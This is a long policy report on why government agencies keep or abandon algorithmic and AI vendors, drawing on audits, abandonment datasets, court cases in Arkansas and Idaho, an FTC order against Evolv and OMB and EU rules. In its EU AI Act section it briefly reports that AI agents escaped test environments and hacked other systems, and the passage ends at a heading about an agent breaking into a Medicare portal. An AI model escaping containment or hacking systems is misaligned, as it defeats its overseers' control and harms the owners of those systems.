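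In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, which read veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts so that it could alert crisis staff. Officials dropped it because it did not improve on the department's existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. SoKat had never entered regular use, so removing it did not take away anything that staff or veterans relied on.

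GAO mentions no scandal or lawsuit behind the decision. News reports usually miss quiet withdrawals like this one. The decision fits Chappidi and Singh's finding that practitioners most often gave up projects because of poor data or weak performance.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was slower to give up a tool that assessed disaster damage from aerial photographs. Staff found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problems, and FEMA decided to keep using the vendor for another 12 months. But by February 2026 it had retired the tool. GAO gives no reason, so FEMA may have changed its mind or kept the vendor for other work. FEMA had also retired a second AI tool, which helped communities plan for disasters. By that month agencies had retired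 three of the 13 purchases, and GAO explained only the decision on SoKat.

The table compares these decisions with those that interviewees described.

| System | Objection | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviewed by a city's IT director | Vendor withheld performance information | Before purchase | Refused |
| Army targeting software | Price | Before purchase | Offer rejected |
| Child maltreatment risk score | Director's doubts about its effect on families | Before launch | Never used |
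| SoKat | Too little benefit for the cost | Before regular use | Retired |
| Zoom | AI notetaker | In use | City stopped paying |
| Enterprise software | AI features that cities could not switch off | In use | Kept |
| FEMA damage assessment | Accuracy | In use | Vendor kept for a year; tool retired by February 2026 |

In four of the seven cases, officials rejected the system before anyone relied on it. Switching costs are lowest at that point, and nobody has to admit that a public service has failed. If this is typical, agencies drop many poor systems early, and the documented failures come from the ones they didn't catch. But seven cases that interviewees or auditors happened to pick cannot show whether it is typical.

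The Veterans Affairs staff who retired SoKat did not record what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined required staff to document lessons, even when they discontinued a system. Under White House guidance, agencies are supposed to share such knowledge, but they were not collecting it systematically. Officials at all five agencies said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

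The four agencies agreed to start requiring these records, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. Officials who spoke to Kawakami and colleagues wanted to go further, with a certification or rating system that would let agencies warn one another about vendors. Either would give the next buyer some evidence of how a product performed in use, which vendors' forms rarely provide.

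## Counts of cancelled systems and statistics on renewal

A few interviews are too small a sample to estimate how often agencies drop weak systems. Two research teams have compiled lists of systems that organisations abandoned. An economist has measured how often US federal agencies bought from the same computer supplier again. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, reports each year how much revenue it keeps from existing customers.

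### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues gathered their 61 paused, cancelled or banned systems from experts, the press, government documents and organisations' websites. Of these, 33 were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 elsewhere in Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand.

Policing and the courts account for 32 of the 61 entries, followed by benefits (12), child protection (5), education (4) and immigration (3). Of the 32, 16 are agencies that gave up face recognition, and another is the decision by Clearview AI, a face recognition company, to stop selling in Canada. Without those 17, policing and the courts would have 15 entries, only three more than benefits.

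Of the cancelled systems, 31 had been in use, nine ended after a pilot and three ended during development. Another 18 cases were pre-emptive bans. The researchers warn that police in some of the places with bans may already have tried face recognition through Clearview, so a few of the bans may have been withdrawals.

They then recorded every factor that contributed to each decision.

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
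|---|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
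| The company withdrew the product | 3 | 5% |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so few cancellations had a single cause.

Officials' doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, which suggests that agencies often do act on poor performance. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tested PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, and decided not to adopt it, partly because of a review by outside experts it had invited. But the list has no separate heading for cost, and an official who drops a tool to save money may well say that it did not work. Budgets played a part in several cities' decisions to drop gunshot sensors.

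The table lists 19 cancellations under legal action, but in nine of them a city council banned face recognition or predictive policing. Lawsuits or formal complaints played a part in the other ten, including the case in which Indiana sued IBM. Those ten are about one in six of all cancellations.

Outside pressure played a larger part in cancellations once a system was in use. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, but apparently to only 7 of the other 30. Legal challenges or government reviews led to 18 of the 31. Theories of blame avoidance and diffuse accountability both predict this, since an agency that has put a system into use has a decision to defend. However, a system in use also harms people, which gives journalists more to report and lawyers more grounds for a challenge.

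The larger problem is that the list contains only cancellations. Activists also protested for years against systems that stayed in use, and without a count of those systems, the 26 cancellations that followed protest do not show that protest makes cancellation more likely.

### Forty campaigns

*The Fall of an Algorithm*, by Johnson and colleagues, covers 40 campaigns to get organisations to abandon an algorithm, 16 of them outside the United States. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16. The researchers chose the campaigns from searches of research articles and three databases of AI incidents, examples they requested from activists and academics, and extra searches for cases outside the United States and Europe.

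The researchers built a timeline for each case from public sources and sorted the events into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

1. *Discovery.* The public learns that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had been trying out predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
2. *Diagnosis.* Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
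3. *Dissemination.* Critics take their case to the press, social media or the streets, as British students did in protest at exam grades that an algorithm had assigned.
4. *Dialogue.* The system's owner responds. An executive at the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then retracted the accusation after an outcry.
5. *Decision.* The owner repairs the system, keeps it unchanged or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
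6. *Death.* The owner moves to something else, and people whom the system harmed seek redress.

They also compared algorithms that fell within days with those that lasted for years, and identified seven factors that seemed to make the difference.

| Factor | Pattern in the cases |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Consumer products fell faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them |
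| Stated purpose | Critics could campaign against a clear aim, such as cutting spending on care |
| Dependencies | Stand-alone tools were easier to drop than tools built into other processes |
| Public notice | Some owners who announced a plan early gave it up before anyone came to harm |
| Access for auditors | Independent tests often prompted abandonment |
| Visibility of criticism | Owners responded faster to press coverage and viral posts |
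| Law and regulation | New bans worked faster than lawsuits under existing law |

The factor about dependencies supports the switching-cost explanation. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm for three years that cut disabled people's home care hours under Medicaid. After a state court ruled against it, officials had to scramble to train people to assess patients instead. The factor about visibility supports blame avoidance. But the researchers found these patterns by reading and comparing cases rather than fitting a statistical model, so the study does not show how much each factor mattered or whether it would matter with the others held constant.

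A timeline can also mislead about causes, as it would in Oregon, where work on a replacement began before the critical news story.

### Why 24 in 40 is not a rate

The 60% abandonment rate may not hold for failing algorithms in general, because the researchers chose cases that had already attracted a campaign and preferred those with enough public documents to build a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer produced new themes. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of events occur, but it does not produce a representative sample. The 40 cases also include consumer chatbots, social media features and hiring software, which public agencies had no part in running.

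The counting rule raises the figure further. Johnson and colleagues treat a product sold to many customers as one algorithm and count it as abandoned if any customer dropped it. PredPol, the predictive policing software, therefore counts as abandoned even though dozens of US police departments had used it and only some had stopped.

This matters most for popular products. Suppose a vendor has n customers, and each independently has a probability p of leaving during the period. The probability that at least one leaves is

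1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a product counts as abandoned when at least one customer leaves. If it has 50 customers, each with an independent 5% chance of leaving, the probability that it counts as abandoned is about 92%, although 95% of its customers would be expected to keep it. With a single customer, the probability would be 5%. Under this rule, Chicago's decision alone would be enough to count ShotSpotter as abandoned.

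The rule suits the researchers' aim of learning how systems come to be abandoned. A study of why agencies stay has to use each agency's contract as its unit instead of the product.

### After the system is gone

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm already in use left its past decisions in place. As far as they could tell, companies did not look again at CVs that hiring software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed child welfare cases.

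Some failures did lead to remedies. British exam boards withdrew the algorithm's grades and used teachers' assessments instead. A settlement in Idaho restored home care budgets that an algorithm had cut, though the case took the claimants' lawyers 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 in expert fees. The Dutch government paid €30,000 each to families it had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position got nothing.

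Redress may affect an agency's decision to drop a vendor in two ways. An agency that expects to compensate everyone a system harmed has a strong reason to stop using it before it harms more people. But if switching the system off looks like an admission of fault and invites claims over past decisions, the agency also has a reason to keep defending it. The Arkansas settlement suggests that agencies can often expect to pay little compensation, which weakens both incentives.

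Vendors usually fared better than their customers. InterRAI, an outside developer, created the Arkansas algorithm, but the state paid the whole settlement. The company behind PredPol could still sell it elsewhere after some cities dropped it, and SoundThinking has kept versions of the software. An abandonment in these counts can therefore mean that one customer left while the product stayed on the market.

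### Incumbents in federal computer purchases

The most useful statistics on whether public buyers return to the same vendor are decades old. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, a 1990 working paper by the economist Shane Greenstein that led to a 1993 article, reconstructed US federal purchases of general-purpose mainframe computers from 1972 to 1983 by comparing each agency office's machine inventories from year to year.

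Among offices that had machines from only one vendor, the share that bought from that vendor again was 84% for Honeywell, 73% for Univac, 60% for Burroughs, 56% for IBM and 46% for Control Data. The IBM figure was oddly low, because in surveys of private companies about 90% of IBM's customers stayed with it, a higher share than for any rival.

One suspected cause was political. A 1965 law gave Congress and the General Services Administration oversight of computer purchases. People in the field widely believed that Jack Brooks, a congressman who helped run that oversight, preferred that contracts go to IBM's competitors.

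Greenstein tested this with a model that predicted which of the five vendors an office would choose. It accounted for the size and purpose of the new machine, the branch of government and the office's existing equipment. The main version covered 559 purchases. The most important detail was which IBM machine the office already had. Programs written for IBM's 1400 series, from the early 1960s, did not run properly on its newer machines, while programs for the later 360 and 370 families did.

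The size of the effect is easier to see with an example. Suppose a vendor would have a one-in-five chance of winning an order from an office where it had no machine. Greenstein's estimates imply roughly these chances if it already had one there, leaving aside the machine's age and the amount the office had invested:

| Existing machine | Chance that its maker wins the next order |
|---|---|
| None from this vendor | 20% |
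| From one of IBM's rivals | 81% |
| IBM, from the 360 or 370 family | 62% |
| IBM, from an older series only | 14% |

The last figure is close enough to 20% to suggest that IBM gained no advantage from offices already owning its old machines. These offices had to rewrite much of their software whether they stayed with IBM or left, so staying saved them little. Greenstein concluded that this incompatibility probably hurt IBM more than any political bias did.

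This is good evidence that switching costs influence public buyers, and it matches the prediction that agencies will leave a vendor when they have to replace the surrounding software anyway. It also suggests that the best time to compare AI vendors may be when the incumbent announces a major new version that would force the agency to move its records and retrain its staff.

Greenstein noted that an agency may buy from the same vendor because switching is expensive or because the vendor is good. The study's data cannot fully separate these reasons, a limit that applies to every renewal statistic. The compatibility result helps distinguish them, but owners of old machines may also have been less satisfied with those machines. The amount an office had invested with a vendor did not reliably predict its choice. This fits switching costs only if most of them are one-off costs, such as learning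 an operating system. The data also leave out offices that bought no new mainframe and do not record whether the old one had failed.

In the late 1970s, federal computer users also complained that the General Services Administration ignored the cost of converting to a new supplier when comparing bids. In the earlier two-vendor example, an agency that ignored the $3 million switching cost would force the incumbent to match its rival's $10 million price instead of charging almost $13 million. But the agency might then pay $3 million to switch for a smaller saving. Cabral and Greenstein (1989), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, modelled this trade-off and found the arguments for counting conversion costs insufficient.

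An incumbent may not have to face rival bids. *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (Greenstein, 1995) found that long experience with an incumbent vendor helped predict whether an agency would hold a competition for its next mainframe. Sacramento's police gave a similar reason when they asked the council to suspend bidding for gunshot detection.

Nobody appears to have repeated this work for modern software or AI. Recent research on federal purchasing covers contracts in general. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, combined data on the competence of federal offices with the results of their contracts, and found that more competent offices got substantially better results. A study of renewals would have to account for competence, because a more competent office may be better both at choosing vendors and at leaving them.

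### SoundThinking's 99% retention rate

Vendors know exactly who renews, and those listed on a stock exchange have to publish some figures. SoundThinking (2026) reported a revenue retention rate of 99% for 2025, down from 105% for 2024. The company calculates it as

retention = revenue this year from last year's customers ÷ last year's total revenue

The rate counts dollars instead of customers, and it includes extra money existing customers spend. A vendor can therefore lose customers and still report a rate near or above 100% if the others buy more.

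The company's revenue retention rate was 99% in 2025, even though Chicago, which had paid about $9 million in 2024, paid nothing. Total revenue in 2024 was $102.0 million, so that year's customers paid about $101 million in 2025. The remaining customers must therefore have increased their spending by nearly 9%, from about $93 million to $101 million. If they had spent the same as before, the rate would have been 91%.

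The rate also responds late. It was still 105% for 2024, because Chicago had paid for most of that year.

Late renewals further distort the rate. In 2025, SoundThinking recorded $4.3 million of catch-up revenue for service it had supplied before the customer signed. Of this, $3.5 million came from the New York police, who renewed two contracts in the first quarter. Any catch-up revenue that paid for service in 2024 inflates the 2025 rate. If all of it did, moving it to 2024 would cut the 2025 rate to about 91%, even with the growth in other customers' spending.

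Smaller cities can leave without much effect on the rate. SoundThinking said in its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that ShotSpotter had more than 170 customers and $67.6 million in annual recurring revenue, which is a little under $400,000 per customer. The $8 million in extra spending could have offset the loss of about 20 average customers.

The published customer numbers are too imprecise to show how many customers left. SoundThinking's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, lists ShotSpotter contracts covering 177 cities and 20 universities and corporations at the end of 2024. The system went live in ten new cities and two universities in 2025. If nobody had left, the total in early 2026 should have been around 200 or more, but the published figure is only "over 170", and one customer may cover several cities. The number of departures could be anywhere from none to more than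 thirty.

MarketBeat, a financial news site, reported that SoundThinking expected to lose about $3.1 million of recurring revenue in 2026, or roughly 3% of its $95.4 million total. That forecast dates from March, before New Bedford and Cambridge decided to stop using the company's sensors. The $95.4 million is based on the assumption that every contract due for renewal will be renewed.

Even on the least favorable reading of these figures, most customers stay each year. SoundThinking told investors in the same earnings call that its products become part of a department's operations, which creates "meaningful switching friction", and a letter to shareholders called this a "multi-year moat". A vendor has reason to exaggerate such claims to investors, and cities have found the sensors fairly easy to give up. But SoundThinking has also reported that its Net Promoter Score, a measure of how willing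 customers are to recommend a product, rose from 66 to about 70. Lock-in and satisfaction would both produce high retention, so retention alone can't distinguish between them, a problem Greenstein also had with mainframes.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these figures shows how much a documented failure changes an agency's decision. Redden and colleagues found 31 systems that agencies stopped after using them. That would be a high rate if 40 systems in use had documented failures, but only 1% if 3,100 did. Retention rates cover all of a vendor's customers without identifying those that knew about a failure.

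Research on renewal lacks a dataset that follows contracts up to their renewal dates. With one, researchers could compare renewal rates between contracts that had an adverse finding from an audit, a court, a regulator or the press and similar contracts without one. Each matched pair would cover the same kind of system, at agencies of similar size, and be at the same stage of the contract term.

If 95% of contracts without a finding were renewed and 85% of those with one, vendors would appear to have lost one customer in ten because of the finding. If both rates were 95%, findings would make no difference to renewal, and agencies' stated concerns would have little effect on their decisions. Comparing the gap in renewal rates for core platforms with the gap for stand-alone tools would test the lock-in explanation. Comparing the gap after obscure audits with the gap after front-page stories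 would test blame avoidance.

Such a study would need more cases than anyone has collected. Detecting a fall in the renewal rate from 95% to 85% with the usual standards of reliability requires about 140 contracts in each group. Researchers would probably have to combine policing, benefits and child welfare systems to reach that number, which would hide differences between them.

Auditors also tend to examine expensive or controversial contracts, which agencies might have dropped anyway, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect of an audit. But agencies may drop some contracts that have no public finding because they privately know of faults, which would make the effect look too small. Choosing contracts to audit by lottery would solve the first problem but not the second.

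Some of the records needed for these statistics exist. US federal agencies rate their contractors' work and store the ratings, along with any contractor reply, in government databases. They generally have to consider past performance when they negotiate larger contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*. But these ratings may miss relevant failures, because a vendor that meets a weak contract could earn a good rating for a system that serves the public badly. For cities, researchers could use council minutes and staff reports like Sacramento's.

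Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, which cities including Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York have set up. To be useful for studying renewals, a register would have to keep its entries after a system is switched off and record when and why the contract ended.

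## Laws and official powers that can end the use of a system

Judges, regulators and central government have powers to stop an agency's use of a system or cut off its vendor against the agency's wishes. If agencies stay with vendors because responsibility for failures is divided among too many parties, these powers should work well, since most of them hold one party responsible.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it can do |
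|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | Judges | A lawsuit by people the system harmed | Stop the agency using the system, or change how it does so |
| Consumer protection order | In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive or unfair conduct by the vendor | Restrict the vendor's claims and, in one case, release its customers |
| Duty to stop | US federal agencies themselves | A "high-impact" system that lacks minimum safeguards | Switch the system off |
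| Suspension and debarment | US federal agencies; ministers in the UK | Misconduct or serious failure to perform | Shut the vendor out of new contracts |
| Spending review | Central government | A political decision | Cancel contracts at many agencies at once |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and national authorities | A breach of the Act | Restrict or withdraw a product, or fine its provider |

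### Arkansas: a ban that lasted five months

Medicaid pays for aides who help disabled people dress, bathe and eat at home. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state gave that job to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a set of questions. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for some of them, said most people's care fell from about eight hours a day to about five, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* (2018). An outside software company ran the algorithm for the state. Senior officials testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody in their department who could explain it, according to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people in the programme.

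De Liban's organisation first sued in federal court in May 2016. One of its clients was Ethel Jacobs, a woman of about 90 with Alzheimer's disease, whose care the state wanted to cut from 46 hours a week to 35. After a three-day trial, the judge ruled that the state could not reduce her hours until it had properly explained why, but the algorithm stayed in use. Jacobs died 11 days after the ruling. *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* (Davis, 2017) reports that Legal Aid asked for about $160,000 in fees and costs and received $83,787.

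Seven people then sued in state court in January 2017. On 14 May 2018, 28 months after the state began using the algorithm, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using it for anyone because the public had not been given adequate notice of the change. The ban would last only until the state adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The department issued an emergency rule, which Griffen suspended. It then held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October. He had also found the department in contempt of court, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in April 2019.

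During the ban, the department said it had no approved way to award care. By the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for their hours of care. Legal Aid wanted the nurses to decide again, but a federal official told the state it could not go back to relying on their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. Child welfare hotlines could return to staff judgment overnight, but this second set of rules prevented Arkansas from doing the same.

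Politics did at least as much as the court to end the use of the algorithm. In September 2018 legislators approved the new rule, but the chairman of their panel, Kim Hammer, told disabled people who had testified that the algorithm was not the system legislators wanted. The department replaced the algorithm in January 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the Legal Aid lawyers, oversimplifies by stating that a court threw the algorithm out, though it also credits journalists with getting legislators to press for a change.

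The replacement also led to a lawsuit. Optum, a health services company, carried out the new assessments, and the state now judged 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, according to the same lawyer's account of the years after 2018. For many, the cuts took effect before they could appeal. The $460,000 that Arkansas paid in 2023 settled a suit over these later cuts, not the original algorithm. Each of the three plaintiffs received $120,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

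### Idaho: unlawful since 2016

Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When the state cut their budgets, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho. The ACLU of Idaho represented the adults in a lawsuit that began in January 2012. In March 2016, federal judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated their right to due process.

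The state agreed to build a new tool, with a goal of two years. The old one would stay in use in the meantime, but nobody's budget would fall below the highest level they had received since July 2011, as the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains. In December 2020 the judge set a deadline of June 2022, which the state missed. A contempt ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), sets out two main reasons:

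- Idaho had accepted federal pandemic money that came with conditions. Federal officials told it to run the old and new assessments side by side until March 2024, and it chose to wait instead.
- The publisher of the new assessment refused to let the people it would score see the user's manual. The judge ruled that they must be able to see it in some cases, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

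The judge held the department in contempt because it had put off the launch on its own authority instead of asking him for more time. He did not blame it for choosing that assessment, since a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped evaluate it. He called part of the decision a close call, and ordered the state to pay the other side's monitoring fees for one year. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". In January 2026 the department told legislators that it was starting over, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

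Switching costs explain Idaho's case better than diffuse accountability does. The injunction restored about $30 million of assistance a year, so taxpayers have borne much of the cost of the bad formula for over a decade, yet the state still has not replaced it. To do so, it needed a new assessment, federal approval and the plaintiffs' cooperation, all while it kept paying for people's care.

In both states, the courts did more to protect people than to remove the software. A federal court's 2024 ruling against Tennessee's Medicaid system likewise left its vendor, Deloitte, in place. In May 2026, legal aid groups brought a similar case against Nebraska over an assessment system that uses an algorithm to cut home care, according to the National Health Law Program, which joined the suit.

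### Evolv: when customers could simply leave

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that are supposed to detect weapons while ignoring keys and phones. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, and misled schools about how much AI improved on ordinary metal detectors. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid no fine, but it had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

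The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covered schools and school districts that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days first, bought 15 or more, or bought extra ones after more than 45 days of use. Evolv had to email eligible customers a notice in fixed wording, with a link to a one-step form. They then had 60 days to cancel without owing anything for the rest of the term.

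Five of the 65 eligible customers, about 8%, cancelled. They had 24 of the 237 scanners, and all five asked to keep them until the end of the school year. Four other customers bought more. These figures come from Evolv (2025), which has an interest in publicising them, but the company also reported the number of cancellations under *Commitments and Contingencies* in the notes to its annual report.

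The order was close to a natural experiment, because it removed the contract as an obstacle and left other conditions alone. Very few customers left, so long contracts were probably not what kept most of them. The result does not rule out other obstacles to switching, because a school that gave up the scanners would still have needed another way to check thousands of bags. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these schools would have left without the offer.

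The notice told schools that wanted to keep their contracts, "you don't have to do anything". A school that never discussed the matter counts as one that stayed, so the 92% figure is a poor measure of how many schools considered the FTC's findings and rejected them.

Some schools had clearly thought about their decision to keep Evolv's scanners. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, quotes a safety director in Madera, California, who had police officers walk through the scanners with every weapon they could think of. A fund affiliated with the article's publisher owned Evolv shares, so its choice of satisfied customers deserves some caution. But the article also reports that scanners in Dorchester County, Maryland, flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans over seven months, and that staff confirmed 123 weapons, or about one for every 272 alarms. One email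 in the county's files defended the scanners with the sentence "Doing nothing was NOT an option."

That email suggests why false alarms did not drive schools away. A false alarm delays a student by half a minute, while a gun in a classroom after the school has removed its scanners could end a superintendent's career. Missed weapons do drive schools away. The school district in Utica, New York, cancelled its contract without a federal order in 2022, after a student was hurt there, according to NBC Chicago. The FTC's complaint describes a stabbing that October with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through a scanner.

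The FTC may not order another right to cancel. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the case against Evolv but opposed the right to cancel, arguing that the agency had no authority to create one. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman two months later, thought it was a close question whether the order counted as an injunction. The complaint also rested on deception, so if a vendor described a poor product honestly, the FTC would instead have to show that the vendor's conduct was unfair.

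### The federal duty to stop

A rule for US federal agencies addresses the problem more directly. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 covers high-impact AI, roughly meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer those affected a way to appeal. An agency that cannot bring a system up to these standards must stop using it.

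The duty is not new. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces minimum safeguards through both the Biden and Trump administrations. The Biden version set a deadline of December 2024, which the Trump version replaced with April 2026. No agency appears to have said publicly that it stopped using a system because of either deadline. GAO found that agencies had retired three purchases by February 2026, before the second deadline. It gave a reason for only one of them, which had cost too much for what it added.

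Agencies may have dropped some systems quietly to avoid the paperwork. They also have easier ways to comply. One is to classify a system as not high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside that category, according to Alder (2026), *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. An agency's own chief AI officer can also grant a waiver. Agencies must disclose their waivers, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. But the Department of Homeland Security's updated policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, even for prohibited uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

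The rule is weak because the agency that chose a system also decides whether the rule covers it, whether it complies and whether to excuse it if it doesn't. If officials keep using failing systems to avoid blame, they will be slow to declare one non-compliant. The rule also does not bind states, cities or police departments, which run nearly all the systems with well-documented failures.

M-25-22 directs agencies to limit lock-in by seeking contract terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge to a successor and making prices clear. The 44 contracts that GAO read predate the memo, so they cannot show whether it works. Lawyers pointed out early on that directives like these could not bind vendors until the federal purchasing regulations changed (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition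 rules* that the General Services Administration took a step in that direction with an AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The final wording included changes that industry groups had asked for.

President Trump's July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in language models may do more to make leaving a vendor cheaper. It told agencies to make vendors pay for decommissioning a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms on bias. OMB's follow-up memo, M-26-04, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The same clause would be just as useful for a model that wrongly denied people benefits.

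### Shutting a vendor out

US agencies grade their contractors' performance on a five-step scale from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory". A poor grade makes the next contract harder to win but does not affect the current one. The grades are not public, so outsiders cannot check how AI vendors score.

Suspension and debarment are stronger powers that normally bar a company from new contracts across the whole federal government. An agency can suspend a company during an investigation or debar it, usually for up to three years. Fraud is the typical reason. A history of unsatisfactory performance also qualifies, but there is no well-known case of an agency debarring a company because its AI worked badly. The best-known recent fight over excluding an AI company from federal work, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, was about terms of use. Even a debarred vendor can usually finish its existing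 contracts, so debarment alone would not have shut down MiDAS or any gunshot sensors.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, comes closer to covering poor performance. A public body may exclude a bidder that performed poorly on an earlier contract and did not improve after a proper chance to do so. Ministers can also put a company on a central debarment list, which serves as a warning to every public buyer or, on the most serious grounds, bars them from hiring it. The first investigations the government announced under this power concerned companies linked to the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017.

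Excluding a vendor for poor performance depends on a record of the failure. An agency that never gave its vendor formal notice to improve, or that renewed the contract, has created evidence in the vendor's favour. A small market also discourages exclusion. A few companies hold most of the expertise in benefits systems, so banning one would leave every state with fewer bidders.

### The 2025 review of consulting contracts

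In February 2025, as part of a Trump administration effort to cut vendors, the General Services Administration told agencies to list all their contracts with ten consulting firms. The firms, which included Deloitte, Accenture and Booz Allen, were due to receive more than $65 billion in 2025 and later years. Each agency had to say by 7 March which contracts it would end. It could keep a contract only if a senior official signed a statement that the contract was critical to the agency's mission. In May the administration added nine more firms to the review.

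The review required agencies to justify keeping a vendor, whereas under the Evolv notice a school that did nothing kept its vendor. That should reduce inertia, but Burton (2025), in *Vendor capture and the limits of fast government reform*, doubted that it would help where agencies depended on the firms. Burton, a former Treasury official who had monitored technology projects at the tax service, argued that many agencies could no longer function without these vendors, and expected officials to write letters defending poor contracts. He recalled asking one team, whose system was crashing, about changing vendors. The team gave as a reason to stay that the current vendor had spent the whole night on the phone fixing a problem.

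The cuts hurt some firms, including Booz Allen, which announced about 2,500 job losses in May 2025 as its work for civilian agencies shrank. But the review targeted spending, not documented failures, and consulting contracts often combine slide presentations with running essential systems. The review also didn't reach the state contracts under which Deloitte runs eligibility systems. Burton proposes a slower alternative, in which the government would pay the incumbent to document its system and remove its proprietary parts, then have an independent team run it alone for a few weeks before the contract ends. The government would therefore spend more on the vendor before it could leave.

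### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats many of the systems described here as high-risk, including those used by police or to decide who gets benefits. Their providers will have to meet standards for data, accuracy and human oversight, and national authorities will be able to order a system off the market. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. An agency can therefore keep a weak system it already has for years, even though the rules would stop it from buying the same system new.

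The Act's powers over general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, took effect sooner. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act.

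Unlike the court rulings in Arkansas and Idaho, a Commission order against one of these models would apply to the provider, and every agency in the EU that used the model, directly or inside another company's software, could lose it at the same time. The Commission would not have to wait for each agency to admit a failure. But the more public services came to rely on a model, the more damage the Commission would do by restricting it.

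## Failures of general-purpose AI in government since 2025

General-purpose AI can draft a letter, summarise an intelligence report or write code, so several departments may use one model for unrelated work. Governments have bought these models quickly since 2025, and a few failures are already well documented. The Pentagon has also removed a model without ever claiming that it worked badly, so an agency's decision to drop a model doesn't necessarily mean the model failed.

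### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

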